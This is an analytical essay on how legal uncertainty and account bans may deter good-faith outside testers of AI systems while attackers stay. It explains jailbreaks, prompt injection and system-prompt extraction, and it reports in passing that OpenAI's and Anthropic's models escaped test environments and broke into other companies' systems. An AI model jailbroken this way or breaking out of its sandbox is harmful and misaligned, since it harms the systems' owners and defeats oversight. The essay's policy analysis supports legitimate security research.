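# Adverse selection when legal ambiguity surrounds AI security research

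## Outside testing of AI systems and the legal rules that touch it

AI security research means testing an AI system to find ways people can misuse it, manipulate it or make it leak data. Developers use their own staff for this and invite some outside specialists to test a system before release. After release, anyone with an account can test it, and academics, independent security researchers and hobbyists do. They are bound by contracts that companies wrote for ordinary customers and by statutes that mostly predate chatbots by decades, so they often can't tell in advance whether a test is lawful. This uncertainty may deter people who would report a flaw while doing little to stop those who would exploit it.

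### What outside testers do

The simplest test is to ask an AI system for something it should refuse. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. An input that gets a model to produce what its developer meant to block is called a jailbreak.

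Other tests look for leaks. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Kumar, Albert and Penney describe how a typical product handles a message. A safety filter first drops requests that the provider does not want to serve. The application then adds a "system prompt", plain-English instructions on how to handle the request, to each remaining request before the model answers it. Providers keep the system prompt from users for competitive reasons. A tester may try to get the model to repeat the system prompt or reveal private data from its training data.

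A newer target is the AI agent, a model with tools that can read an inbox, browse the web or run programs on its user's behalf. Agents are open to prompt injection: someone places text where the system will read it, so that the system follows that person's instructions. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, lists a web page, a PDF and an email as possible hiding places, and the attacker never has to touch the agent itself. Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, put the weakness down to how language models take in text. The operator's instructions and the outside material arrive as a single stream, with no enforced boundary between them. (Legal writers often use "prompt injection" for jailbreaks as well, which makes some of their arguments easy to misread.)

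The tester then reports the finding to the company or the public. Willison (2026), a programmer who logs such reports, covered two in August. One was an exploit against a coding agent, and the other was a paper on extracting the hidden reasoning that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return to customers only in encrypted form.

### Models at home and models behind an account

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A tester can download these and run everything on her own computer, which removes most of the legal trouble. Park and Albert (2024) point out in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* that research that touches only your own devices generally does not violate the main US anti-hacking statute, because there is no unauthorized access. Nobody can switch off her copy, though a license may still restrict what she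 does with the files.

A hosted model runs on the company's machines, and an outside researcher can reach it only through an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares this with earlier technologies. People can use a search engine without an account, and outsiders can see many social media posts, but only the customer who asked can see a chatbot's answers. The developer therefore has unusually tight control over who can examine the model.

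Hosted models are also harder to study. The company may change or retire a version during an experiment, and when a request fails, the tester often cannot tell whether a filter, the model or the user interface stopped it. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers test these systems anyway because millions of people use them, so a flaw does harm immediately.

### One test, from sign-up to publication

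An independent tester in the United States who opens an account to find out whether a hosted chatbot leaks data has made a contract. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), using the service is enough to count as agreement. Courts are less willing to enforce such take-it-or-leave-it terms than negotiated agreements, according to Park and Albert, but someone who has created an account will often struggle to argue that the terms do not bind her.

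OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict outside testing in their terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". A sentence in that policy protects security research, but it covers people who use Claude to test other systems that they own or have permission to test, not people who test Claude's own guardrails.

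A researcher who signs up under a false name could also be accused of fraud for giving false information. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) extends this concern to the test itself, because researchers who probe a model's guardrails may give it false information, and some well-known jailbreaks rely on a made-up story.

When she sends her first test, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) becomes relevant. This federal statute bans intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information that way. It also covers damage to computers. If she is testing an agent, the test may also reach machines whose owners never agreed to it. This has happened in developers' own tests. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and took roughly 17,000 actions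 in under two days, compromising systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during testing.

Section 1201 of US copyright law bans bypassing encryption and other technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, even if the researcher never infringes the copyright. Good-faith security research has an exemption, which the Copyright Office must renew every three years. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* warns that AI testers also look for discrimination, inaccuracy and other bad output, which a security exemption may not cover. HackerOne has a stake in this because it sells bug bounty services, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and lobbied for a wider exemption. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright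 Office* agrees that breaking encryption for non-security AI research probably remains illegal. An exemption from Section 1201 also does not exempt a researcher from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

Trade secret law, which protects confidential business information that gives its holder an economic advantage, could matter when a researcher gets a chatbot to recite its system prompt. Park and Albert think the law is unlikely to apply to a researcher with no inside information, and reverse engineering is generally allowed unless it breaks a non-disclosure agreement or similar contract. But OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid reverse engineering in their terms, so a researcher who violates those terms may also face a trade secret claim.

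Privacy law also matters if a researcher captures messages between an agent and other people. The federal Wiretap Act bans intercepting electronic communications in transit without the consent of at least one party. The Act doesn't bar her from capturing her own chat with an agent, because she is a party to it. Some states require everyone's consent in certain circumstances.

A researcher who finds a flaw then has to decide whether to tell the company. According to *Coders' Rights Project*, from the advocacy group EFF, reporting the flaw may reveal that she broke the law and invite a lawsuit or an investigation, but staying silent may leave a serious flaw unfixed.

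She reports it, waits, and publishes. Defamation law lets a company sue over false statements of fact that harm its reputation. Truth is a complete defense, and on matters of public concern the company must also show that she knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Her contract may restrict her more than defamation law does. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment, "including reputational harms". On its face, that wording is broad enough to cover an accurate but embarrassing paper.

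A tester in Britain would be subject to the Computer Misuse Act, the main UK law against unauthorized access to computers. In *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) criticize both this act and the CFAA for failing to distinguish malicious hacking from good-faith research, which means testing to find and fix flaws in a way meant to avoid harm. American law could also apply to the tester, since it can cover acts abroad that have effects in the United States.

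### Who can do what to her

The quickest sanction is closing a researcher's account, which a company can do without going to court. Anthropic reserves the right to warn, throttle, suspend or terminate on suspicion alone. OpenAI offers an appeal. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had suspended researchers without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* calls such blocking common, but it summarizes the same project, so it isn't independent evidence. A ban is serious for someone who studies hosted models because it also ends any other work that depends on the account.

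The researcher may next receive a threatening letter. Anyone can send one, and she has no general duty to answer or obey it. But some courts have treated a letter together with the terms of service as a sign that she no longer has authorization, which can turn a contract dispute into a CFAA problem. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report that researchers found threats disruptive and costly even when the legal basis was doubtful and nobody followed through.

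In a civil suit, a court can order the defendant to pay money or to stop. OpenAI sends most disputes with its customers to private arbitration but keeps the right to ask a court to halt "unauthorized use or abuse". Park and Albert note that companies seldom sue over terms of service because the damages would usually be small and the publicity bad. The CFAA extends the right to sue to anyone harmed by the access, provided the loss is at least $5,000. In some jurisdictions, the cost of investigating the intrusion counts toward that sum.

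Researchers can face prison or a criminal record only if a government prosecutes them. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its lawyers not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research, though that guidance does not bind the courts.

| Rule | Private claim | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Yes, by the company | No |
| CFAA | Yes, by anyone harmed, above $5,000 | Yes |
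| Section 1201 | Yes | Only for willful acts done for commercial or financial gain |
| Trade secret law | Yes | Yes |
| Wiretap Act | Yes | Yes |
| Defamation | Yes, by the person or company criticized | No |
| Computer Misuse Act (UK) | Not under the Act itself | Yes |

### Strict rules and unclear rules

People who complain about these laws often run two things together. A strict rule forbids a lot. An unclear rule leaves people guessing what it forbids. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing is strict and, at its core, perfectly clear: the tester in the example knows that she is breaking it. (Its edges are blurrier. The same document permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", and it is not obvious where evaluation stops and safety testing starts.)

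A more basic uncertainty about the CFAA is whether it covers talking a chatbot past a refusal. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that liability depends on whether a user gets past a closed "gate" into a part of the system that is off limits to her. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a refusal is such a gate because the restriction is in code, and talking the model past it resembles feeding rogue commands to a database through a search box, which is illegal. Kilovaty concedes, though, that guardrails are hard to classify under the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between real barriers and mere speed bumps.

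Khanna reaches the opposite conclusion about text planted on a web page. The person who planted it never passes a gate, because the agent reads the page with its own valid permissions. Kumar and colleagues instead see a reasonable case that both direct and planted prompts violate the statute, even in good-faith tests, though they accept that courts could read it more narrowly. OpenAI has told a court that the New York Times "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. Reading these sources carefully will leave a tester less sure of her legal position.

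This doubt predates ChatGPT. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) examined how the same statute applies to a paid image-recognition service. Park and Albert attribute the doubt to broad wording and a shortage of court cases. American law normally becomes clearer as judges decide disputes, but few disputes about security research reach a decision.

Contractual limits and uncertainty about the CFAA call for different remedies. Clarifying the CFAA would not help a tester whose account the company has closed under a clear contractual ban. But permission from the company can settle the contract question and most of the CFAA question, since liability under the statute depends on whether access was authorized.

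Economists use the term "adverse selection" for cases in which one price or rule applies to people who differ in ways nobody can see, and the better ones leave. If an insurer charges everyone the same premium, the healthiest customers have the most reason to drop out. Similarly, a jailbreak looks much the same on an AI company's servers whether its author means to report it or sell it, so the same rules apply to both.

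Legal ambiguity causes adverse selection in AI security research only if it drives away people who would report the flaws they find and leaves people who would exploit those flaws roughly as active as before. If it deters both groups, some reports are lost but AI systems gain some protection, which may be a worthwhile trade. If it deters neither, it doesn't change who tests the systems. If careful testers leave because of strict terms and closed accounts, the mix of people probing AI systems may still get worse, but clarifying the law would not bring those testers back.

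## The case that unclear rules drive out careful testers and leave attackers

Security researchers made this argument about ordinary products long before people began jailbreaking chatbots. Dark Reading's *Vulnerability Disclosure Deja Vu* describes how a team at IOActive, a security consulting firm, tried to report flaws in a digital lock. According to press reports, the team contacted the manufacturer privately, and the manufacturer replied through lawyers who mentioned the copyright act that contains Section 1201. The article argues that only attackers and criminals gain if researchers come to fear that kind of reply. Burglars who find the same flaw wouldn't report it to the manufacturer, so they wouldn't receive such a reply.

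A tester who plans to report a jailbreak in a hosted AI system could lose her reputation, job and account, and she can't be sure that her testing is legal. People who plan to use the jailbreak for fraud already know that they are breaking the law, and they try to stay hidden. Legal uncertainty therefore deters mostly the tester. Since 2023, several groups have made this argument to AI companies and governments.

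### What testers told each other in 2024

Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 with expertise ranging from testing AI systems to law, made the fullest statement of the case in March 2024. They argue that companies write their terms to deter misuse, but that the same terms also apply to people who want to report problems. To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The group withholds most details to protect the researchers, but one case is public. An artist tested Midjourney's image generator and found a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. Midjourney also added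 the warning "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You" to its terms, for anyone who knowingly infringes intellectual property at the company's expense.

The group warns that the risk of losing an account may put many researchers off altogether. Many of those who do test wait for someone else to go first and then go no further than that person did. They may also show their results only to close contacts, or choose milder tests, such as testing text instead of more disturbing images. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without risking an account. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre also raises a concern about careers, since a researcher who annoys an AI company may want a job there later.

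The evidence is weakest on the people the argument is about, those whom legal risk deterred from doing the research. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and the authors call the sample skewed because it includes only people who chose to do the research. The paper may therefore understate the fear, but nobody counted how many people had left. The authors also say that OpenAI's enforcement was "often lax", even though many researchers were nervous about testing its models.

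One objection is that academics publish many jailbreak papers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) respond in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a policy memo to Congress, that much of this work comes from labs with direct connections to the companies they assess. Researchers without such connections, "of which there are thousands", may not be willing to take the risk. That is plausible, but the memo gives no count of researchers who held back. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre also state without qualification that safety testing brings no additional safety risks, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. They are more careful in their academic paper with other co-authors, where they acknowledge that others may weigh the risk of misuse differently and that the trade-off needs more empirical study.

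Longpre and colleagues come closest to a selection argument in a single sentence. They write that without enough protection for research, "a mismatch can develop between malicious and non-malicious actors", because well-meaning people are discouraged from looking into the flaws that attackers exploit. They present this as a possibility rather than a finding. The sentence is part of their case for protecting researchers' accounts and concerns bans and blocked requests, so on its own it doesn't show that unclear law has the same effect.

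### Seven companies compared

The same paper compares seven companies' policies from early 2024 for GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and other models of that generation. All seven companies had rules on acceptable use. They differed much more in what they offered researchers who broke those rules for a good reason.

| Company, early 2024 | Bounty for security flaws | Protection for testing how the model behaves | Explained how it enforced its rules | Appeals process |
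|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partial, scope unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | None | Little or nothing | No |
| Anthropic | No | None | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Privacy and security flaws only, such as leaks of training data | Little or nothing | No |
| Cohere | No | Allowed stress testing, without a legal promise | Little or nothing | No |
| Inflection | No | None | Little or nothing | Yes |
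| Midjourney | No | None | Little or nothing | Yes |

Meta and Anthropic promised some protection for conventional security research, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher therefore learns whether the promise covers her only after she has run the test. OpenAI had the widest protection of the seven companies, and it added the part on academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper. Even so, OpenAI did not reply when the authors emailed to ask which research its usage policy exempted.

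In February 2025 Stanford HAI republished the comparison and noted some later changes. Anthropic had started a bounty for "novel, universal jailbreak attacks" in high-risk fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, and OpenAI now listed "model issues research" as part of what it protected. Based on the 2024 review, the brief concluded that none of the seven offered comprehensive protection. The comparison doesn't cover the rules of late 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic still forbid outsiders to jailbreak their models without permission.

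### Security research and everything else

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter released with the paper. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes its requests for legal protection for good-faith testing and for independent reviewers to handle applications for access. According to a passage of the letter that Klyman and colleagues reproduce, people who look for security holes in traditional software can rely on promises from companies, settled customs for disclosing flaws, and the Justice Department's policy of not charging them, while people who test whether an AI system is safe or trustworthy have "few such protections". ARVA, an organization that works on AI flaws and includes one of the letter's authors, called such studies "legally risky" when it endorsed the letter.

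The signatures show that many people in the field want the remedy, but supporters could sign the letter without having abandoned a project, so the signatures aren't evidence of 350 abandoned projects.

The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for a friendlier legal environment for security testing, made much the same complaint to governments a few months earlier. In December 2023 it proposed that they "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming", which means testing a system the way an adversary would. According to its *What We Do*, the council's advisers include people from HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti, which sell bug bounty services and would gain if more testing became lawful, as well as people from Microsoft and Intel, whose own products outsiders test. It would therefore be unfair to treat the council purely as a sellers' lobby.

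Its reasoning depends on the same gap that weakens the Section 1201 exemption. The Justice Department's policy covers testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may leave out tests for discriminatory or inaccurate output. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, a post co-written by Harley Geiger, the council's coordinator at the time, calls such testing "guardrail hacking" and says it is unclear whether the protections for security research extend to it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used "red-teaming" for both kinds of test. HackerOne (2025) complained that the department's charging policy still did not explicitly cover such work, though HackerOne had asked for a change.

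This gap gives AI testers a legal doubt that people who test ordinary software mostly don't have, and it is the strongest reason to treat AI as a special case. It is unclear how many people this doubt has stopped. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that Geiger told a workshop on outside AI testing that real-life examples of chilled research would be very helpful in arguing for legal protection, which suggests that Geiger had few of them.

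### A model of the decision to test

None of these groups sets out its reasoning formally, but a small model is enough to show what has to be true for them to be right. A person tests an AI system if

b > q × p × L

Here b is what the person expects to gain. For a researcher that might be a publication, a bounty or the satisfaction of getting a flaw fixed, and for an attacker it is the proceeds. The chance that the act counts as unlawful is q, and the chance that someone identifies the tester and pursues the matter is p. L is the loss if both happen: legal fees, damages and perhaps a lost job or a criminal record. The expected legal loss is the product of q, p and L.

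Legal ambiguity affects q. If a researcher has no idea how a court would rule on a jailbreak, her q may be around one half. Her p is high because she publishes under her own name and first writes to the company that could sue her. Attackers hide, so their p is low. They also intend fraud, theft or extortion, which is unlawful whatever a court decides about jailbreaks, so their q is already 1 and clearer law can't change it.

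The following numbers are purely illustrative.

| Person | b | q | p | L | Expected cost | Tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, unclear law | $4,000 | 0.5 | 0.05 | $200,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Researcher, clearer law | $4,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | $200,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Attacker, under either | $50,000 | 1 | 0.003 | $500,000 | $1,500 | Yes |

The attacker is certainly breaking the law and stands to lose far more than the researcher, yet his expected loss is less than a third of hers. To deter him by raising p alone, the authorities would have to increase the chance of catching and pursuing such people from 0.3% to above 10%. A much smaller change would be enough for the researcher, who tests as soon as q drops below 0.4.

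She would also test if p were slightly lower. At 3%, her expected cost is $3,000, and she goes ahead even though the law is just as unclear. This is the weakest point in the example. As Park and Albert note, companies seldom sue over their terms of service, and the Justice Department has told its lawyers not to charge good-faith security researchers. The true p for an AI tester could easily be well under 5%. The argument still holds if researchers believe p is higher, since people act on the odds they perceive. It is also somewhat stronger because some people dislike unknown odds and behave as if q were worse than their best guess. University lawyers often do this, and Stanford HAI points out that some research organizations put projects through legal or institutional review, where a ban in the terms of service may be enough to stop them.

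Clearer law helps the researcher only if it favors her. If an appeals court held that every jailbreak of a hosted model violates the CFAA, the law would be clear, but her q would be 1 and her expected cost would double to $10,000. People who say that ambiguity drives out careful testers want it resolved in the testers' favor, which is why the Hacking Policy Council wants governments to "extend" protections as well as clarify them.

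Some people with bad intentions may also have a q below 1. Someone who sells a jailbreak without ever using it, for example, may have a decent legal argument. This makes no difference for the attacker in the table, because a q of 0.5 only lowers the expected cost from $1,500 to $750, against a gain of $50,000. But a petty seller who faces the same p and L and expects to make $1,000 would stay out at a q of 1 and go ahead at 0.5. So a rule that lowers q for everybody would let in some small-time offenders along with the researchers.

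The model so far also leaves out the sanction that Longpre and colleagues document best, which is losing an account. A company can impose it whether or not the test was lawful. If s is the chance that the company closes her account and A is what this costs her, the researcher tests only if

b > q × p × L + s × A

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a ban that would cost her $20,000 in disrupted work. That adds an expected $4,000, which brings her total to $5,000 even under the clearer law, so she stays out. A favorable ruling on the CFAA would not help her unless the company also agreed not to ban her account. An attacker usually has less to lose from a ban on any one account, although bans on credit cards and email addresses do impose some cost.

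### From one decision to the mix of testers

Suppose 100 people outside a company are probing its model, of whom 80 would report what they find and 20 would exploit it. If legal risk drives out half of the honest testers and none of the malicious ones, 40 honest and 20 malicious testers remain, and the malicious share rises from 20% to 33%. The one-half is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real fraction.

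There are still 20 attackers, though, so the harm comes from fewer flaws being reported and fixed before an attacker uses them, not from the attackers' higher share itself. Suppose, again for illustration, that each honest tester has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that they all miss it is about 20% with 80 testers and about 45% with 40, so the flaw is more than twice as likely to still be there for attackers to use.

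This calculation treats the honest testers as interchangeable, and they probably aren't. Those who stay will tend to have a large b or a small L, such as members of well-known labs with lawyers and friends at the company. If Klyman and colleagues are right about who publishes now, those who leave are less connected. They may also be the ones who test things that insiders overlook. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses that outside researchers found in models after release, including guardrails that failed in languages with little training data and ways to remove a model's safety training through the company's own customization service. Losing 40 testers who all try the same thing would do much less harm than losing the only one who speaks a given language.

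The company could also lose very little information, even if it gets much less email, if the 40 who leave are mostly beginners repeating known jailbreaks. The model can't settle this because it doesn't include how good each tester is.

### The likeness to used cars

The economist George Akerlof described the classic case of adverse selection in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers of used cars know whether their cars are good, but buyers don't, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, so she keeps her car. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers lower their offers, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out as well.

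In Akerlof's worked example, restated here in dollars, the whole market disappears. Owners value their cars at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers value each car at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody buys. The same happens at any other price, because the average car on offer is never worth more than three quarters of the price to a buyer.

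AI testing resembles this market in that companies can't see what testers intend, and uniform rules burden some honest people more than they are willing to accept. But applying Akerlof's idea to AI testing is an inference from what Longpre and colleagues say. They describe an "asymmetry" between malicious and non-malicious actors in their post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, but don't use the term "adverse selection" there or in their paper.

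The comparison is imperfect because nobody is buying or selling here, so no price falls as the mix gets worse. In the example with 100 testers, the 40 honest people who remain face the same q, p and L as before. They had already decided that testing was worth it and have no new reason to quit, so the process stops at 33%.

This process continues only if companies react to the worse mix by tightening their rules, and if the tighter rules again deter mainly honest people. If half of the remaining honest testers left, there would be 20 of each kind, and after another such round malicious testers would outnumber honest ones two to one. A company might well react this way, since stricter enforcement looks sensible if most of the jailbreaks in its logs come from people with bad intentions. But the known cases don't fit this pattern. Midjourney tightened its terms to deter people examining its handling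 of copyright, so it was responding to embarrassing research rather than to a growing share of malicious testers. OpenAI loosened its rules after reading what researchers had to say.

Companies would also struggle to notice that the mix of testers and attackers had changed. Someone who buys a bad used car finds out within a few months. An AI company learns about flaws from the people who report them and from the misuse it detects, so it can miss attackers who keep a flaw secret for later use. A drop in reports could mean either that careful testers have left or that the model has improved.

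The analogy gets the attackers' interests backwards. The owner of a lemon wants good cars to stay on the market because they hold the price up, whereas an attacker wants honest testers to leave because they get flaws fixed. This difference makes the departure of honest testers more harmful than the analogy suggests, but it also removes the mechanism that makes Akerlof's market collapse. There is still a selection effect, but it may happen once and then stop.

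### Conditions that only honest testers will accept

A company that can't tell who is honest can still offer terms that only honest people would want. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked this out for insurance in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976). An insurer that can't tell careful customers from accident-prone ones offers two policies. One covers every loss at a high premium, and the other is cheap but leaves the customer to bear a good part of any loss. Careful customers pick the cheap policy because they rarely have losses. If the uncovered part is large enough, accident-prone customers prefer to pay for full cover. The insurer can then tell the two groups apart by the policies they choose, a method economists call screening.

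For AI testing, the offer is legal protection for anyone who meets a set of conditions. It separates researchers from attackers only if the protection is worth the burden of the conditions to a researcher but not to an attacker.

With the figures from the earlier example, it is easy to design conditions for legal protection that the researcher would accept and the attacker would refuse. Under unclear law the researcher stays out and gains nothing. With full protection she gains $4,000, so she will accept any conditions that cost her less than that. The attacker is already testing, and protection would save at most $1,500 in expected legal costs, so the attacker will refuse conditions that cost more than that. A duty to report every flaw promptly and never exploit it would cost the attacker most of the $50,000.

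However, an attacker can accept the conditions and then break them, for instance by reporting a trivial flaw and keeping the valuable one. The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose addresses this for lawsuits by basing protection on what the tester actually did, judged afterwards. Someone who exploits a flaw forfeits the protection, so an attacker who gets caught is no better off than without the offer. This approach works less well for account bans. If a company promises in advance not to block registered testers, an attacker who registers keeps access until somebody notices the abuse. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling legitimate researchers from malicious ones is the hard part of protecting accounts, and they suggest that universities and other outside bodies could vouch for applicants.

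Vouching can help screen out criminals, because proof of a university post is easy for a professor to provide and hard for a criminal to get. But it is also hard for an honest hobbyist to get. The requirement sorts people by employer, which separates them by intention only to the extent that the two are correlated. It could exclude researchers without connections, the group Klyman and colleagues worry about most.

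Some familiar conditions do little to screen out attackers. Disclosure policies commonly require a tester to keep a flaw confidential for a fixed period after reporting it, usually 90 days. A researcher then has to delay her paper and may lose credit to someone faster, while an attacker would have kept the flaw secret anyway. There may be good reasons for the delay, such as giving the company time to fix the flaw, but the duty to report is the condition an attacker can't accept.

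## The case that the law is not the main barrier

The argument about careful testers assumes that they run a real risk of breaking the law. A rival view is that many of them stay away because companies can close their accounts, and that the federal statutes that worry researchers cover very little of what they do to a chatbot. On this view, q × p × L in the model above is small and s × A is large, so the researcher in that example would have no reason to go ahead even if every legal risk vanished.

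The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) contains the fullest official statement of the view that the law is not the main barrier. In it, Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, advised against an exemption for AI research.

### The request and its opponents

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201's ban on bypassing technical locks, on the Register's advice. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers study bias in generative AI models. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and the policy group OpenPolicy wanted it to cover other harmful output too, as did a group of academics that included Klyman and Longpre. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner sent letters stressing the value of such research.

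The opponents were ACT, a trade group for app developers; the two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners. No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name. The disc licensors worried that, because manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and players, an exemption for "AI systems" might let people break the copy protection on films. The argument that mattered most in the end came from a lawyer for Joint Creators II, who told the hearing that if fear of violating a service's terms was stopping projects, "nothing else is going to matter", because the Copyright Office cannot release anyone from a contract.

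Perlmutter called the research "socially important" but recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian followed her advice that month, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. She did not think the researchers were infringing anyone's copyright. If their copying raised an issue, she wrote, all four fair use factors would favor them. They lost on causation because she found they could not show that, but for Section 1201, they could lawfully access the software they needed.

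She also narrowed the request to hosted systems, citing the researchers' own work. She took Longpre and colleagues' remark about Llama's popularity as evidence that testers of downloadable models did not need help.

The petitioners' draft exemption also would not have helped the people who asked for it. It covered testing on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of whoever ran the system. A tester with the company's permission does not need an exemption, and the testers in the record did not have permission.

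### Closed platforms

Perlmutter's broader reason was that the researchers' problems came from testing on somebody else's computers. The academics complained that companies suspend researchers, change models mid-study, withhold details of the output that they used to provide, and do not always reveal which model is answering. Companies could do all of this even without Section 1201.

The academics had also written that the risk of losing an account "by itself" may dissuade researchers, and Perlmutter italicized those two words. She quoted Longpre and colleagues' warning that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions". Longpre and colleagues were arguing for protecting accounts as well as changing the law, but Perlmutter used their warning to argue that changing this particular law would achieve nothing.

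Her reasoning is hard to fault for a tester who worries only about losing an account, but it is less convincing for someone who faces several risks at once. A researcher may be willing to risk a ban or a lawsuit but not both, in which case removing either risk would be enough to bring the researcher back. The academics made a similar point when they said that the threat under Section 1201 "compound[s]" the effect of losing an account. In the model, both risks are on the same side of the inequality, so neither can be singled out as the cause when removing either would change the researcher's decision. But the petitioners had to prove that Section 1201 made a difference to somebody, and they presented no researcher who was deterred by the combination.

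### Account checks, rate limits and guardrails

Perlmutter's narrower ground was that the researchers were not circumventing anything. The statute protects a measure that "effectively controls access to a work", which means that it normally requires users to supply information or apply some process, with the owner's authority, to gain access. Circumventing the measure means decrypting, bypassing, disabling or impairing it without that authority. Perlmutter considered each of the three kinds of barrier the petitioners named.

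**Account checks** are access controls under Section 1201. A login page asks for a password, which is the kind of information the definition describes, and anyone who hacked the login system could violate the section. But the researchers were talking about milder conduct, namely opening an account while intending to break the terms, opening another after a ban, or borrowing a colleague's. Most district courts that have considered such conduct hold that a person who enters a valid password has not circumvented the password system, even if she had no right to use the password. In a 2004 case that Perlmutter relied on, the defendant had logged in with a password that the plaintiff had generated, and the court held that this did not circumvent the password system.

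In a footnote she adds, "This is not an approval of this conduct." She decided only that the conduct fell outside Section 1201 and outside her power to exempt. The decision does not give researchers official permission to get around a ban.

**Rate limits** cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time. Perlmutter thought that they fail the definition because they require the user to hold back, whereas a lock requires her to supply something. A program that waits longer after each rejected request is complying with the limit, and OpenAI publishes instructions for writing one in its own documentation. She was less sure about testers who spread their requests over several internet addresses. The record on that was "thin", and she relied on a single 2016 ruling about a website that blocked traffic from some internet providers but stayed open to visitors from others.

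Perlmutter gave the most space to guardrails, which she sorted into filters, system prompts and safety training. None of them requires the user to supply a key. An almost unlimited variety of requests gets through, and the filters let through a lot that they should stop. In one study in the record, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even though nobody was attacking them.

This last point is weaker than it looks, because a measure that often fails can still count in law as controlling access. An American court found in 2000 that the feeble encryption on DVDs did control access to films. The absence of any key is the better argument, because it doesn't depend on how well the filters work.

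Perlmutter then thought that even if guardrails did count as locks, a jailbreak would not circumvent them, because the system processes it in the same way as any other message. A user who writes a jailbreak may defeat the guardrail's purpose but does not disable it, and what happens to that user next depends on how the company interprets its terms. The technique in the record closest to traditional circumvention adds seemingly random text to a request, but she wrote that even this may affect the model's training no more than a cleverly worded question does. She also doubted that researchers circumvent a guardrail when they weaken a model's safety training by training it further on their own data, partly because customers sometimes do this by accident.

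### The Commerce Department's dissent

The statute requires the Register to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, and the NTIA wanted to grant the exemption. It agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak, where a researcher gets a model to reveal the system prompt that its developer trained it to keep secret. The NTIA considered this circumvention.

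That position is more careful than it might seem. When a tester gets a chatbot to write an insult it was supposed to refuse, it is odd to say she gained access to the insult, because it did not exist until she asked for it. A system prompt already exists, its developer keeps it from users, and it may be long and original enough for copyright to protect it, so extracting one is closer to picking a lock than other jailbreaks are. Perlmutter replied briefly, referring back to her general reasoning about prompts without addressing hidden text separately.

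The NTIA also disputed that a contractual ban makes the statute irrelevant. Breaking a user agreement may have milder consequences for a researcher than liability under Section 1201, so she could reasonably be willing to break the agreement but still fear the statute. The agency gave weight to academics who said the statute worried them apart from the risk to their accounts. Perlmutter found those statements too vague because none named an abandoned project.

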